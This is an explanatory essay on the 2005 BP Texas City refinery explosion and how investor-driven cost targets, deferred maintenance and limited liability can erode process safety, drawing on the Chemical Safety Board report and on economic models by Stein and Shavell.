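# Profit pressure and process-safety failures in hazardous industries, and what they imply for AI developers

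## The Texas City explosion and the basic ideas of process safety

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes. It matters at sites that hold large amounts of flammable or poisonous material, such as oil refineries and chemical plants. Most of the work is routine, such as inspecting pipes, calibrating gauges, training operators and employing enough of them. The accidents it prevents are rare, so a firm can spend less on it for years and see no harm. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Investigators asked whether BP had spent less on process safety in this way, and the case is one of the most closely documented of its kind.

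The Texas City refinery is about 30 miles southeast of Houston and was BP's largest in the world. The fullest account of the accident is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue regulations or fines.

### How the tower overflowed

The accident began in a unit that made high-octane ingredients for gasoline. The unit included a 170-foot distillation tower, which separated a liquid mixture by boiling it. Lighter hydrocarbons rose as vapour and left through a pipe at the top. Heavier ones collected at the bottom and ran out through a valve to storage tanks. Normally, the liquid at the bottom was about 6.5 feet deep.

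BP had shut this section down for maintenance on 21 February. In the early hours of 23 March the night crew began refilling the tower and went well past 6.5 feet, as crews usually did, because a low level could damage the furnace that heated the tower. A high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m., but a second, independent alarm a few inches higher failed to sound. The crew stopped when the level transmitter, the instrument that sends a reading to the control room, showed 99 per cent. The transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, and the liquid had already risen above that span.

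The day shift took over with a one-line entry in the logbook to go on. At a morning meeting, the shift director later said, managers agreed not to start this section, because they believed the storage tanks were full. Nobody told the crew. The board operator, who runs the unit from the control room, understood only that he should not send the heavy liquid to storage, so he kept the outlet valve shut. At 9:51 he restarted the feed. For just over three hours liquid flowed in at about 20,000 barrels a day and practically none flowed out. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later worked out the true levels:

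| Time | True level (feet) | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 13.3 | 99% | 8.95 |
| 11:16 a.m. | 67 | 93% | 8.65 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 98 | 88% | 8.4 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 140 | 80% | 8.0 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 158 | 78% | 7.9 |

The reading fell because this type of instrument calculates the level from the buoyancy of a body hanging in the liquid. Once the liquid covers that body completely, the reading depends only on the liquid's density, which was falling as the liquid heated up. Because the instrument was wrongly calibrated, the reading stayed in a range that looked normal. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), in the statement that accompanied its report, traced the calibration error to data sheets that had probably not been revised since 1975. Workers could not check the level by eye because the tower's sight glass had been too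 dirty to read for several years.

At about 12:40 the crew saw the pressure climbing, attributed it to overheating, and vented some of it. The board operator, now worried that nothing was leaving the tower, began to open the outlet valve. Liquid started to flow out at 12:59, but at first this made things worse. The hot liquid leaving the bottom passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the contents of the tower heated quickly and expanded. The level kept rising even after the total quantity of liquid had begun to fall.

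At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into the overhead pipe, which ran 148 feet down the side of the tower to three relief valves. The weight of the liquid raised the pressure at the valves from about 21 to about 64 pounds per square inch, well above the setting of just over 40 at which they opened. They stayed open for six minutes and sent about 51,900 gallons into a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects material released from a unit in an emergency. This drum vented to the open air through a tall stack. The drum, the stack and the connected pipework took roughly 32,000 gallons, and another 12,000 ran into the sewer. The remaining 7,600 or so came out of the top of the stack as a geyser in under two minutes and evaporated into a cloud as it fell. At 1:20 the cloud ignited, most likely from the engine of a diesel pickup idling 25 feet from the drum.

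All 15 of the dead were contractors working in or near trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum. The trailers were there for maintenance work on a neighbouring unit, and nobody in them was involved in the startup. Autopsies found that all 15 died from blunt force, probably from pieces of the trailers. Of the 180 people injured, 66 needed medical treatment or were unable to do their normal work.

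### Two kinds of safety

Refineries also have ordinary accidents, in which people slip, fall from ladders or burn their hands. Preventing these is called personal safety, and US firms usually measure it by the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers each year.

A site with few injuries can still have a high risk of explosion. Texas City had a very low injury rate, yet 23 people died there in the 30 years before the explosion, three of them in 2004. A large workforce has enough small injuries in a year to show a trend, but a vapour cloud explosion may not happen in anyone's working life, so its absence is weak evidence that the risk is low. Injuries and explosions also need different remedies, since a campaign about handrails may well prevent falls but will not fix a miscalibrated transmitter.

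### Why one failed safeguard is seldom enough

Engineers put several safeguards, called layers of protection, between a hazard and the people near it, so a disaster happens only if several fail together. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body, ranks safeguards by reliability. Passive ones, such as keeping less hazardous material on site, come first because they have almost nothing that can fail. Active ones, such as an automatic shutdown, come next because they must work when needed. Procedures come last because they depend on somebody doing the right thing in time, and that person may be tired. The Texas City operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 consecutive days.

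Preventing the tower from overfilling depended mostly on people. No device cut off the feed when the level rose too high. The crew had a written procedure, a transmitter with its alarm, one independent alarm and the sight glass. If all those failed, the relief valves were meant to stop the tower from bursting. They did, but they emptied into a drum too small for the flow. The drum's high-level alarm did not sound until the moment of the explosion, so the board operator thought the drum was not filling.

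The last layer of protection was keeping people at a distance. BP's rules required a safety review before startup, including a check that everyone without a job to do there had left the area, but nobody did the review. For trailers, BP used a workbook inherited from the previous owner, which exempted any building from further study if its occupants spent a combined average of less than 200 hours a week in it over the year. A trailer that was full of people for two months and gone for the other ten could pass that test, and nearly every trailer at the refinery did.

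Layers of safeguards can make a disaster rare, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose four safeguards stand between an overfilled tower and a death, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 overfillings (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If general neglect leaves each safeguard failing half the time, all four fail together once in 16. A fivefold increase in each safeguard's failure rate therefore makes the disaster 625 times as likely. This calculation does not hold if a single fault can disable several layers at once, as when a transmitter and its alarm share one bad signal.

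The same arithmetic explains why a site can run badly for a long time without a catastrophe. In February 1994, another tower in the same unit overfilled while a faulty transmitter misled the operators. The relief valves opened and a large amount of vapour escaped from the blowdown stack, but it did not explode. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined the computer records of 19 startups of the 170-foot tower between April 2000 and March 2005. It found that in 15 of them, including the fatal one, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range. Crews had seen this end safely many times, so they had some reason to think it was normal.

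Engineers can also rely on a layer of protection without checking its condition. A review of the unit's relief system had concluded that an overfilled tower was not a credible event, citing the level transmitter and its alarm. But neither instrument was on the refinery's list of critical equipment, and operators had reported the transmitter as faulty before the startup.

### What the safeguards cost

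Safeguards wear out, so most of their cost recurs. Preventive maintenance is inspection and repair on a schedule, before equipment fails. Running equipment until it breaks can be sensible for a light bulb, but it is a poor policy for an alarm, because people may not notice that an alarm is broken until they need it.

Some maintenance is impossible while a unit is running. Technicians cannot open a vessel full of hot hydrocarbons, and they cannot work on an instrument unless valves can seal it off from the process. Refineries therefore plan turnarounds, which are shutdowns of a unit for inspection, repair and upgrades. The refinery pays for the work and loses revenue from the halted production, and a job that misses its turnaround may have to wait for the next one. Restarting the unit afterwards is also dangerous. In 1996 Amoco, the refinery's owner at the time, analysed 15 years of its operations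 and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal running.

Companies record this spending under different headings. Fixed cash costs, such as pay, training and routine maintenance, do not vary with output. Calibrating a transmitter and employing a second board operator are both fixed cash costs. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived equipment, which companies charge against profit over several years. An example is replacing the open stack with a flare, which burns released flammable gas safely.

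The difference affects how much a cut raises this year's profit. In another invented example, a refinery cancels a $10 million flare that would have lasted 20 years. It keeps $10 million in cash, but this year's profit before tax rises by only about $500,000. If it instead cuts $10 million from training and routine maintenance, that profit rises by the full $10 million. A manager who is short of profit will therefore look for savings in different places from one who is short of cash.

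Spending on safety can be classed as either maintenance or capital spending. When BP reviewed the refinery's history in 2002, it included four things in "total maintenance": routine work, turnarounds, capital projects needed to meet safety standards, and capital spending needed to keep the plant running safely. A statement that a company "cut maintenance" could refer to any of these, and the effect on risk would be quite different depending on which was cut.

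### Two owners and three inquiries

Amoco, an American oil company, owned the refinery until BP took over the plant in their 1999 merger. Much of what failed in 2005 was older than the merger. The blowdown system dated from the 1950s. In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment and did not connect them to a flare. BP's engineers proposed connecting them in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. Two companies in turn left the stack open to the air, and any explanation based only on the character of BP's management has to account for that.

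BP published its own investigation report in December 2005. According to the CSB, the company stressed afterwards that the explosion would not have happened if the crew had followed the procedures. That is probably true, but it does not explain why crews had repeatedly departed from the procedures during startups while managers certified those procedures as accurate every year. Trevor Kletz, a process safety engineer whom the CSB quotes on this point, compared blaming accidents on human failing to blaming falls on gravity, which is correct but does not help prevent more of them.

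CSB investigators spent two years on the inquiry, conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They looked for causes in the organisation as well as in the equipment, as the board that examined the loss of the space shuttle Columbia had done. For the first time in the agency's history, they studied a company's safety culture, up to the level of its directors.

The third inquiry began after the CSB urged BP, in August 2005, to appoint independent experts. In response, BP set up and paid for an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, which reported in January 2007. The Baker Panel examined safety management, safety culture and corporate oversight at all five of BP's US refineries. It was not asked to find the root causes of the Texas City explosion, so its findings are good evidence about how BP ran its refineries but weaker evidence about why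 this tower overflowed.

BP had given its refineries cost targets, and some of the safeguards at Texas City were in poor condition, but those two facts do not establish that pressure for profit helped to cause the failures. A causal account has to trace a financial target to a plant's budget, from the budget to a job that nobody did or a post that nobody filled, and from that gap to a particular safeguard that failed on 23 March. Some of the failures look, at least at first sight, like plain mistakes that more money would not have prevented. Engineers who thought an overfilled tower was not a credible event had little reason to ask for an automatic cut-off. Amoco's workbook allowed trailers closer to process units than sturdier buildings, on the mistaken theory that a trailer rolls over in a blast and its walls and roof do not collapse on the occupants.

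## How investor expectations become a plant's budget

Shareholders' expectations reach a refinery as financial targets, not as decisions about how often to calibrate its level transmitters. Head office gives the targets to a division, which passes them on to its sites. By the time a target reaches the person who schedules inspections, it looks like an ordinary budget.

### From a forecast to a site budget

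Managers of a listed company know quite precisely what investors expect. Analysts at banks and brokerages predict its earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares), and the average of their predictions for a coming quarter or year is the consensus forecast. The company can move that average by giving guidance, which is its own indication of future results. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed about 400 finance executives and found that 81 per cent gave analysts at least a little guidance. Most of the chief financial officers they interviewed steered analysts towards a figure below the company's internal target, so that the company would probably beat the forecast.

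Internal targets are therefore often tougher than the public one. Several of the interviewed officers said their company budgeted for earnings above the consensus forecast and tied bonuses to an even higher "stretch goal". A site manager may face a higher target than investors asked for.

An invented example shows how a small disappointment for investors can become a large cut at one plant. A company has a billion shares, and analysts expect it to earn $2.00 a share this year. Its managers now think it will earn $1.94. To close the gap, they need another $60 million after tax, or $80 million before tax at a rate of 25 per cent. The chief executive asks the refining division for half of the $80 million, and the division splits its $40 million share among its refineries in proportion to their fixed cash costs. A refinery with $200 million of those costs, a quarter of the division's total, has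 to save $10 million.

The $10 million cut is only 5 per cent of the refinery's $200 million in fixed cash costs. But $150 million of that goes to wages and contracts that the manager cannot change before the year ends. The cut has to come from the other $50 million, which pays for overtime, training courses, inspections and routine repairs. A 3 per cent shortfall in the company's earnings has become a 20 per cent cut in the spending that the manager controls, without anyone deciding that inspections matter less or asking which refinery was in the worst condition.

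The last step is often a performance contract, which lists the results a manager has agreed to deliver and helps set the manager's pay. Once the $10 million is in the contract, overspending on repairs counts as the manager's personal failure.

### Why maintenance and training are easy to cut

A cut in routine maintenance or training raises this year's profit by its full amount, unlike a cut in capital expenditure. Managers can also make such cuts quickly. A refinery can cancel next month's training course and still produce as much gasoline that month.

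A company's accounts do not show the work it has left undone. Skipping $10 million of inspections raises its profit and, unlike borrowing $10 million, adds no liability to its balance sheet, although the company may still need the inspections and may pay more for them later. Investors who see operating costs fall cannot easily tell whether the company has become more efficient or has stopped looking after its equipment.

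Accountants call this kind of cut real earnings management, which means changing operations to report higher earnings now. It is usually legal, and it differs from adjusting the accounting, for instance by assuming a higher return on the pension fund. One executive told Graham and colleagues that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting policies but cannot easily challenge operating decisions made in the ordinary course of business.

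Turnarounds are large and come years apart. Some companies charge the whole cost against profit when the work happens, while others record it as an asset and charge it gradually until the next turnaround is due. Suppose a turnaround costs $50 million and is due every five years. Under the first method, postponing it for a year raises this year's profit by $50 million. Under the second, the gain is about $10 million, because the company avoids only the first year's charge. In both cases the company keeps the $50 million in cash for another year, and the unit earns money when it would have been idle. Spreading the cost therefore weakens the temptation to postpone but does not remove it. BP's 2002 analysis of Texas City counted turnaround spending separately from routine maintenance, so a fall in the refinery's fixed cash costs does not by itself show that it postponed turnarounds.

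### What executives say they would sacrifice

Graham and colleagues did most of their survey in November 2003. They emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of an association of financial executives and received 267 replies, then collected another 134 on paper at a conference in New York. About one in ten people they approached took part. The main results come from 312 public companies. They also interviewed 20 executives separately from the survey.

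The executives were asked what their company might do, within accounting rules, if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80 per cent agreed that it would cut discretionary spending, and the survey's examples of such spending were research, advertising and maintenance. About 55 per cent would delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8 per cent would alter accounting assumptions, although executives may have been reluctant to admit this so soon after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals.

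In another question, executives had to accept or reject a project that would return 16 per cent. The company's capital cost 12 per cent, so the project was worth doing. But analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share that quarter, and the project would reduce earnings by 10 cents a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average stated probability of going ahead |
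|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally valuable in every row. The large drop in the probability of accepting it comes in the second row, where accepting it would make the company miss the forecast. In that row, companies that gave analysts a lot of guidance put the probability at 56 per cent, against 64 per cent for those that gave little.

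The managers' reasons for meeting earnings benchmarks were mostly about reputation. Some 86 per cent said meeting them built credibility with investors, and 77 per cent said it helped their own standing outside the company. Only 40 per cent said it helped employees earn bonuses. Asked more generally, 78 per cent said they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings. Many thought this was right for the company because they expected investors to overreact if it missed a benchmark.

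It is uncertain how far these findings apply to refineries. The executives were describing what they might do, and the question about spending grouped maintenance with research and advertising. A company that would cancel an advertising campaign but never an inspection could truthfully have answered yes. Only about 5 per cent of the companies were in transport or energy. The interview evidence is a little more direct. Deferring maintenance came up as one way to hit a target, and 15 of the 20 executives thought every company would or should take steps of this general kind if they were within accounting rules and not too costly. But the question did not mention safety, and an executive willing to put off repainting the offices might be reluctant to delay a relief-valve test.

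The private companies in the survey had no share price to protect, but 86 per cent said they would cut discretionary spending, much the same as the public companies. There were only about 45 private companies, so the small difference could easily be chance. Many had lenders to satisfy instead, and about 70 per cent said that meeting earnings benchmarks helped them avoid breaking the conditions of their loans, against 27 per cent of public companies. Taking a company private would therefore not necessarily protect its maintenance budget.

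### Why managers cut even when investors expect it

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may skimp on maintenance to raise profits even when investors know they do this. This answers the objection that skimping would gain nothing because investors would discount the profits.

In a simplified version of his model, a manager cares about today's share price, P, and about the company's long-run value, V. The manager gives a weight of α to the price and the remaining weight to long-run value, and so tries to make this sum as large as possible:

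αP + (1 − α)V

The weight α is higher for managers who expect to sell shares soon, or whose company faces a takeover or needs to issue new stock. The manager can cut an amount m from spending that investors cannot see. Each dollar cut raises P by b dollars, because investors treat higher earnings now as a sign of higher earnings later. The cut also lowers V by c(m), which is the long-run damage after subtracting the money saved. The first few dollars do little harm and later ones do more. The manager goes on cutting until the gain from one more dollar equals the loss:

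αb = (1 − α)c′(m)

Here c′(m) is the long-run loss from the last dollar cut. If the manager cares only about long-run value, α is zero and he or she cuts nothing.

The following invented example shows why managers still cut maintenance when investors expect it. Suppose that α is 0.5, b is 1 and c(m) is m²/20, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The manager then cuts $10 million, which lowers long-run value by $5 million. Investors expect this, so if the company reports earnings of $110 million, they subtract $10 million and correctly conclude that the underlying figure is $100 million. Now suppose an honest manager makes no cut and reports $100 million. Investors cannot see the extra maintenance, so they still subtract $10 million and conclude that the underlying figure is $90 million. Compared with making the cut, the price is $10 million lower and long-run value is $5 million higher,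 so a manager who weighs the two equally is worse off.

So the manager cuts maintenance, investors are not fooled, and the company is worth $5 million less than it could have been. Everyone would prefer that the manager not cut and that investors not expect a cut, but the manager cannot prove to outsiders that the maintenance is being done. If α falls to 0.2, the cut shrinks to $2.5 million.

The model depends on investors being unable to see the cut. Stein therefore expected companies to protect spending on plant and equipment, which investors can find in the accounts, and to cut spending that investors can't distinguish from other operating costs. His examples were extra attention to clients and low prices to win market share. Routine maintenance and training are at least as good examples.

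How strong the effect should be in refining is less clear. Investors react most to this year's earnings when those earnings predict future earnings well. Refining margins fluctuate widely, so a sensible investor might not infer much from one good or bad year.

### The case that markets reward long-term investment

Many economists doubted that stock markets make companies short-sighted. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* sets out the reasoning for an ideal market. The share price rises as soon as investors learn of a worthwhile project, such as modernising a factory, so even a trader who plans to sell next week gains from an investment that will take ten years to pay off. The paper then examines ways real markets fall short of this ideal, such as price swings that have nothing to do with a company's business.

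Michael Jensen, an economist whom Stein set out to answer, thought investor pressure was good for companies because it stopped managers from spending money on projects that suited themselves. He cited a 1985 study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, which found that share prices rose when companies announced higher capital spending, except in the oil industry. That exception might mean that investors were short-sighted about oil, or that oil companies were spending on poor projects.

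In reply, Stein argued that prices would rise on such announcements even if managers were investing too little. Managers who demand too high a return approve only their very best projects, so news of an approval is especially good. There is some evidence that companies do demand too much. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites surveys in which firms required higher returns than their cost of capital implied, though head offices might also require more because project proposals tend to be optimistic.

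The argument about announcements mostly doesn't apply to process safety. Companies announce new plants but not routine pipe inspections, so investors get no chance to reward a company for inspecting on time. Jensen's suspicion of waste is harder to dismiss, because some spending described as maintenance surely is wasteful and an outsider cannot easily tell which. BP's executives in London had the same difficulty judging spending at Texas City.

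### BP's promise of 1999

On 15 July 1999 the newly merged BP Amoco briefed financial analysts. In its *Trading Statement* (1999), the company promised to cut its annual costs by $4 billion, sell $10 billion of assets and raise capital spending to a total of $26 billion, all within the three years to the end of 2001. It aimed to raise its return on capital by as much as six percentage points.

BP Amoco was under pressure to cut costs because oil had fallen to around $10 a barrel and BP's underlying earnings, The Independent reported, had dropped by 37 per cent in the last quarter of 1998. John Browne, the chief executive, said that investors would compare the oil industry's performance with that of other sectors, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *No obituaries yet, says BP Amoco chief*. When the companies announced their merger in August 1998, they forecast savings of $2 billion, according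 to The Independent's *BP Amoco to axe another 4,500 jobs*, so the new target was double the old one. The Independent reported that the shares rose 2 per cent to a record on the news, and analysts told the Los Angeles Times, in *BP Amoco to Sell $10 Billion in Assets*, that Browne was setting the industry's pace in reducing expenses.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes the target for BP's business units from an email headed "Message from Site Leadership", dated the same day as the briefing. The units were to cut their cash costs in 2001 by at least 25 per cent from the 1998 level. The head of refining and marketing told his executives that the 25 per cent was more of a directive than a loose target. Browne also set a three-year target of $1.4 billion in cuts for refining and marketing. If those cuts were part of the $4 billion the company had promised investors, the division had to deliver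 about a third of the total.

One refinery's leader refused to implement the full cut because he thought a cut of this size would be unsafe after those of the 1990s. Texas City's managers instead had a written strategy to cut costs hard, and faster than other refiners. The refinery's fixed cash costs fell by 23.2 per cent after inflation between 1998 and 1999, close to the reduction BP had asked for over three years. The cuts affected turnarounds, inspection and maintenance staff, the central training organisation, safety committee meetings and fire drills. Over the same period, capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45 per cent, or $33 million. A site leader evidently had some room to resist, and managers in Texas bear part of the responsibility for these cuts.

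The dates also suggest that investor expectations don't fully explain the refinery's cuts. Texas City's strategy document is dated 12 July, three days before the briefing, and a target announced in mid-July cannot explain savings from the first half of the year. Some of the cuts probably came from the original merger plan. Part of what BP promised investors may have been savings its units were already making.

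BP's behaviour also differs somewhat from that in Stein's model, where managers hide their cuts. BP announced the total and won praise for it, but investors could not tell from a figure of $4 billion that one refinery would hold fewer fire drills. The rise in the share price does not show that investors wanted less spending on safety, because they may have been welcoming the extra capital investment that BP promised in the same announcement.

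The company then reported publicly on its progress against the promise. BP Amoco's *Chief Executive's Presentation* on the 1999 results reported $2.1 billion in savings so far and 18,000 fewer jobs. Earnings per share, excluding special items, rose from 23 cents to 32 cents, though the oil price had also recovered. In BP's *AGM Statement* on the following year, Browne attributed the results more to improved productivity than to strong oil and gas prices.

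### Benchmarks as a budget norm

BP executives in London relied heavily on Solomon Associates to judge whether a refinery was spending too much. The firm compares refineries of similar type and complexity on operating cost, staffing, energy use and the share of time equipment is available. The Texas City refinery used these comparisons to allocate money and wrote them into performance contracts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that none of Solomon's measures dealt specifically with process safety.

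Solomon's figures showed Texas City spending more on maintenance than comparable refineries. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the head of refining and marketing that their new goal was to "close the 25 percent gap". In Jensen's view, pressure should work this way, with managers using comparisons to find waste and targets to cut it. The managers themselves partly blamed the refinery's middling returns on badly directed past investment.

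Solomon's 2004 figures ranked Texas City 79th of 82 US refineries for the availability of its equipment. A refinery in poor repair can spend more on maintenance than others because its equipment keeps breaking. Texas City's maintenance spending had risen by 33 per cent in 2003 and 2004, and much of the increase went on unplanned shutdowns and failures. Cutting the budget to the average would not have brought its equipment up to average condition. Texas City did spend more than average, but managers could not tell from the benchmark whether to spend less or to spend the money before equipment failed.

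### The targets of 2002 to 2005

In August 2002 a study that the site's director had ordered recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. Two months later the group vice president for refining wrote that the division's finances were much worse than expected and that it was in "crisis mode". At Texas City, the manager of the West Plant, which included the unit that later exploded, told supervisors that safety should not suffer, but also told them to make several cuts, one of which was to run no new training courses. His message is a fair example of how a financial warning turns into a local decision, since the vice president did not have to mention training for it to be cut.

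BP described its system of delegation in its 2003 *Management Framework*. The board delegated authority to the group chief executive, who delegated it to the heads of the divisions. Each business unit's leader worked under a performance contract that gave the most weight to financial results and cost reduction. The board's limits on the chief executive mentioned safety only in general terms. He had to consider how health, safety and environmental consequences would affect long-term shareholder value, and no employee was to substitute his own attitude to risk for that of the shareholders. Read literally, the second rule did not allow a cautious site leader to spend more on safety than shareholders would want. The framework also limited capital for refining because of that business's "volatility".

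In August 2003, managers at BP's Texas City refinery were proposing to spend $150 million over five years on repairing its infrastructure. BP's refining executives, meanwhile, had asked for a project to improve the refinery's competitive position, and the project team was looking for more than $30 million in capital cuts and a $140 million increase in annual operating profit. The executives complained that Texas City earned too little for what it cost. It contributed 10 per cent of BP's refining profit but used 18 per cent of the capital that the company's refineries needed for environmental and safety compliance.

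That comparison assumes compliance spending should follow profit, but a refinery's need for it depends much more on the age and complexity of the equipment. BP's managers described Texas City as the most complex refinery in the world by a factor of two. An old, complex and only moderately profitable site will look bad on this measure, yet cuts are most likely to be dangerous at such a site. An internal audit in September 2003 found that Texas City had a "checkbook mentality", in which staff spent the money on hand and did not ask for enough to deal with the risks they had identified.

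Scarce capital also affected which safeguards the refinery chose. In July 2004 its managers presented a strategy of relying on people and operating controls rather than new hardware wherever possible. They acknowledged that this would place greater demands on staff working within a "shrinking margin for human error". It meant choosing procedures because they required less capital, although the Center for Chemical Process Safety ranks them as the least reliable kind of safeguard.

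BP's Texas City refinery made more than $1 billion in 2004, the most in its history and more than any other BP refinery. Late that year, BP's refining leadership still set it a "challenge" to cut its 2005 budget by 25 per cent. The first proposals took the cut from capital spending, including money for legal compliance and safe operation. The refinery's leader argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of the money restored. In February 2005, his managers were still asking for another $41 million, to come from the 2006 budget.

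This is the clearest evidence that a struggling plant did not force the cuts on BP. It is weaker evidence about what caused the explosion, which happened on 23 March, less than three months into the 2005 budget year. Few of the projects cancelled in that budget could have been finished by then, whereas the cuts of 1999 and 2002 had years to do damage.

BP's documented targets ran for a year or more, whereas critics of short-termism usually blame quarterly earnings, and the survey asked executives about a quarter. The 1999 cost reduction was to take three years, the 2003 refinery plan covered ten, and the 2005 challenge covered one. The evidence doesn't show that the pressure was quarterly, but a target of one to three years is still short for a refinery whose blowdown system dated from the 1950s.

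The 1999 cuts are also much more clearly connected to shareholders than the later ones. In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's account, the pressure of 2002 to 2005 began with refining executives in London, who were worried about their division's finances and about how much capital Texas City used. They presumably had investors in mind, but a division head competing for capital with oil fields and gas projects might have pressed the refinery just as hard if a single family had owned BP.

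## Why postponing safety work can look profitable

A manager who has to save $10 million will usually propose repairing a worn relief system next year, rather than never repairing it. Simple arithmetic can show when a year's delay is profitable. The delay is often profitable for the firm even when it leaves the people the plant might harm worse off.

### The arithmetic of a year's delay

Suppose a repair costs C. By waiting a year the firm keeps that money for longer and can earn a return on it, or avoid borrowing it. At an annual rate of r, the delay saves about rC. In the meantime the worn equipment raises the probability of an accident that year by Δp. If an accident would cost L, the delay adds Δp × L to the expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. Waiting pays when

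rC > Δp × L

Suppose that delaying a $10 million repair for a year saves a firm $1 million, at an annual rate of 10 per cent. The delay also raises the chance of an accident by 1 in 1,000, and the accident would do $2.5 billion of harm. That adds $2.5 million to the expected harm, which is more than the delay saves, so the firm should do the repair now. But if the firm would have to pay for only $500 million of the harm, its own expected loss rises by only $0.5 million, and it gains by waiting. With these figures, any firm that expects to bear less than $1 billion of the harm will prefer to delay.

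A firm can estimate the saving much more accurately than the risk. The $1 million comes from a contractor's quotation and an interest rate, while the 1 in 1,000 is an engineer's judgement. If the true probability were below 1 in 2,500, delay would be the right choice even for a firm that bore the whole loss. No refinery runs long enough for anyone to tell from its accident record which of those two probabilities is closer to the truth, so a finance director who doubts the engineer's estimate isn't necessarily reckless. The calculation will probably come out much the same next year, so one delay can grow into a backlog.

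### Harm that the firm does not pay for

The $2.5 billion includes harm to contractors, neighbours and their families, which the firm counts only if somebody makes it pay. The firm never pays for some of this harm, because a neighbour may be unable to prove what made her ill and no payment fully makes up for a death.

Liability law narrows this gap by making firms pay for the damage they cause, but it cannot take more than a firm has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows. An injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, since it loses everything in both cases. In his model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The best level of care for society makes this total as small as possible:

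x + p(x)L

If a firm has assets of y, less than L, and is indifferent to risk, it instead minimises

x + p(x)y

A firm that could cause more damage than it can pay for takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough it takes none. It may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

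These results are for strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less care than it should have. Suppose the invented plant's chance of an accident is 2 in 1,000 a year with the repair and 3 in 1,000 without it, and the firm has $500 million. Under strict liability, the repair reduces the firm's expected payments by only $0.5 million. Under negligence, a firm that does the repair owes nothing after an accident, while one that delays can expect to pay $1.5 million (0.003 × $500 million). That is more than the $1 million it saves by delaying, so it does the repair. This advantage depends on a court being able to tell, years later, which repairs a careful firm would have made, and it shrinks if the victims must prove that the missing repair caused the accident.

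Insurance can make up for a firm's lack of assets, but a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it. At a fair price, full cover for the invented plant would cost $5 million a year with the repair done, and four-fifths of that would pay for harm the firm could not have paid for itself. If the firm does insure, its care depends on what the insurer can see. An insurer that knows about the delay will add $2.5 million to the premium, and the firm will do the repair. An insurer that does not know will charge the same either way, and the firm keeps the $1 million. Shavell thought insurers could check cheaply whether a firm had installed a safety device, but would find it harder to judge how well it trained its operators. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached the same conclusion about compulsory insurance. On this reasoning, an insurer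 could easily have seen that Texas City had no flare on its blowdown drum, but would have struggled to discover that a level transmitter was miscalibrated.

Fines could in principle cover whatever compensation leaves out. In *United States v. BP Products North America Inc*, the ruling that accepted BP's guilty plea over the explosion, Rosenthal (2009) set out the limits on such fines. A court could fine a company for a felony up to $500,000, twice the company's gain from the offence, or twice others' losses from it, whichever was greatest. A fine of twice the gain removes the profit from a delay only if the firm has at least an even chance of having to pay it. When prosecutors act only after a disaster, the chance may be a few in a thousand. A fine of twice the victims' losses would deter much more, but the limit went back to $500,000 if the calculation would unduly complicate or prolong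 the sentencing. Rosenthal thought that having to prove the victims' losses in BP's case would probably do so.

### The manager's shorter view

Even a firm that would pay for all the harm may postpone the repair if it puts a high value on having money now. In the invented example, delay saves $2.5 million at a discount rate of 25 per cent, and above that rate waiting looks profitable. Few companies borrow at 25 per cent, but a division with a fixed capital budget might well have another project that would earn that much. The relevant rate is then the return on the project it would have to give up to make the repair.

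The manager who decides also has a shorter horizon than the firm. On an annual budget, the delay saves the whole $10 million this year, four times the full expected loss of $2.5 million, and a successor may have to pay next year's bill.

The manager will probably never see the accident, either. At an annual risk of 1 in 500, about 994 of every 1,000 managers who stay three years would leave without one (0.998 × 0.998 × 0.998). If they all postponed the repair for those three years and the risk rose to 3 in 1,000, about 991 would still leave without an accident, and with lower costs. Their superiors could not identify the careful managers by looking at accidents. A company that owned 50 such plants should expect an accident about once in ten years even with the repairs done, so the risk is much easier to see from head office than from any one site.

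### When safety pays for itself

A common objection is that this should not matter much, because a major accident costs a company so much that safe operation is good business. Shavell's model partly supports the objection. Under strict liability, a firm that has to pay for the whole loss and has the assets to do so takes the right amount of care if it is indifferent to risk, and presumably more if it dislikes risk and cannot insure.

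The model treats the firm as a single decision-maker who knows the probabilities. The objection is therefore most convincing for a rich company whose owner also runs the plant and expects to keep it for decades. It is also convincing for equipment that breaks often. If a pump fails twice a year, the losses come out of the same budget as its maintenance, so its manager soon learns what neglect costs. Managers seldom learn this from postponing work that prevents a rare explosion.

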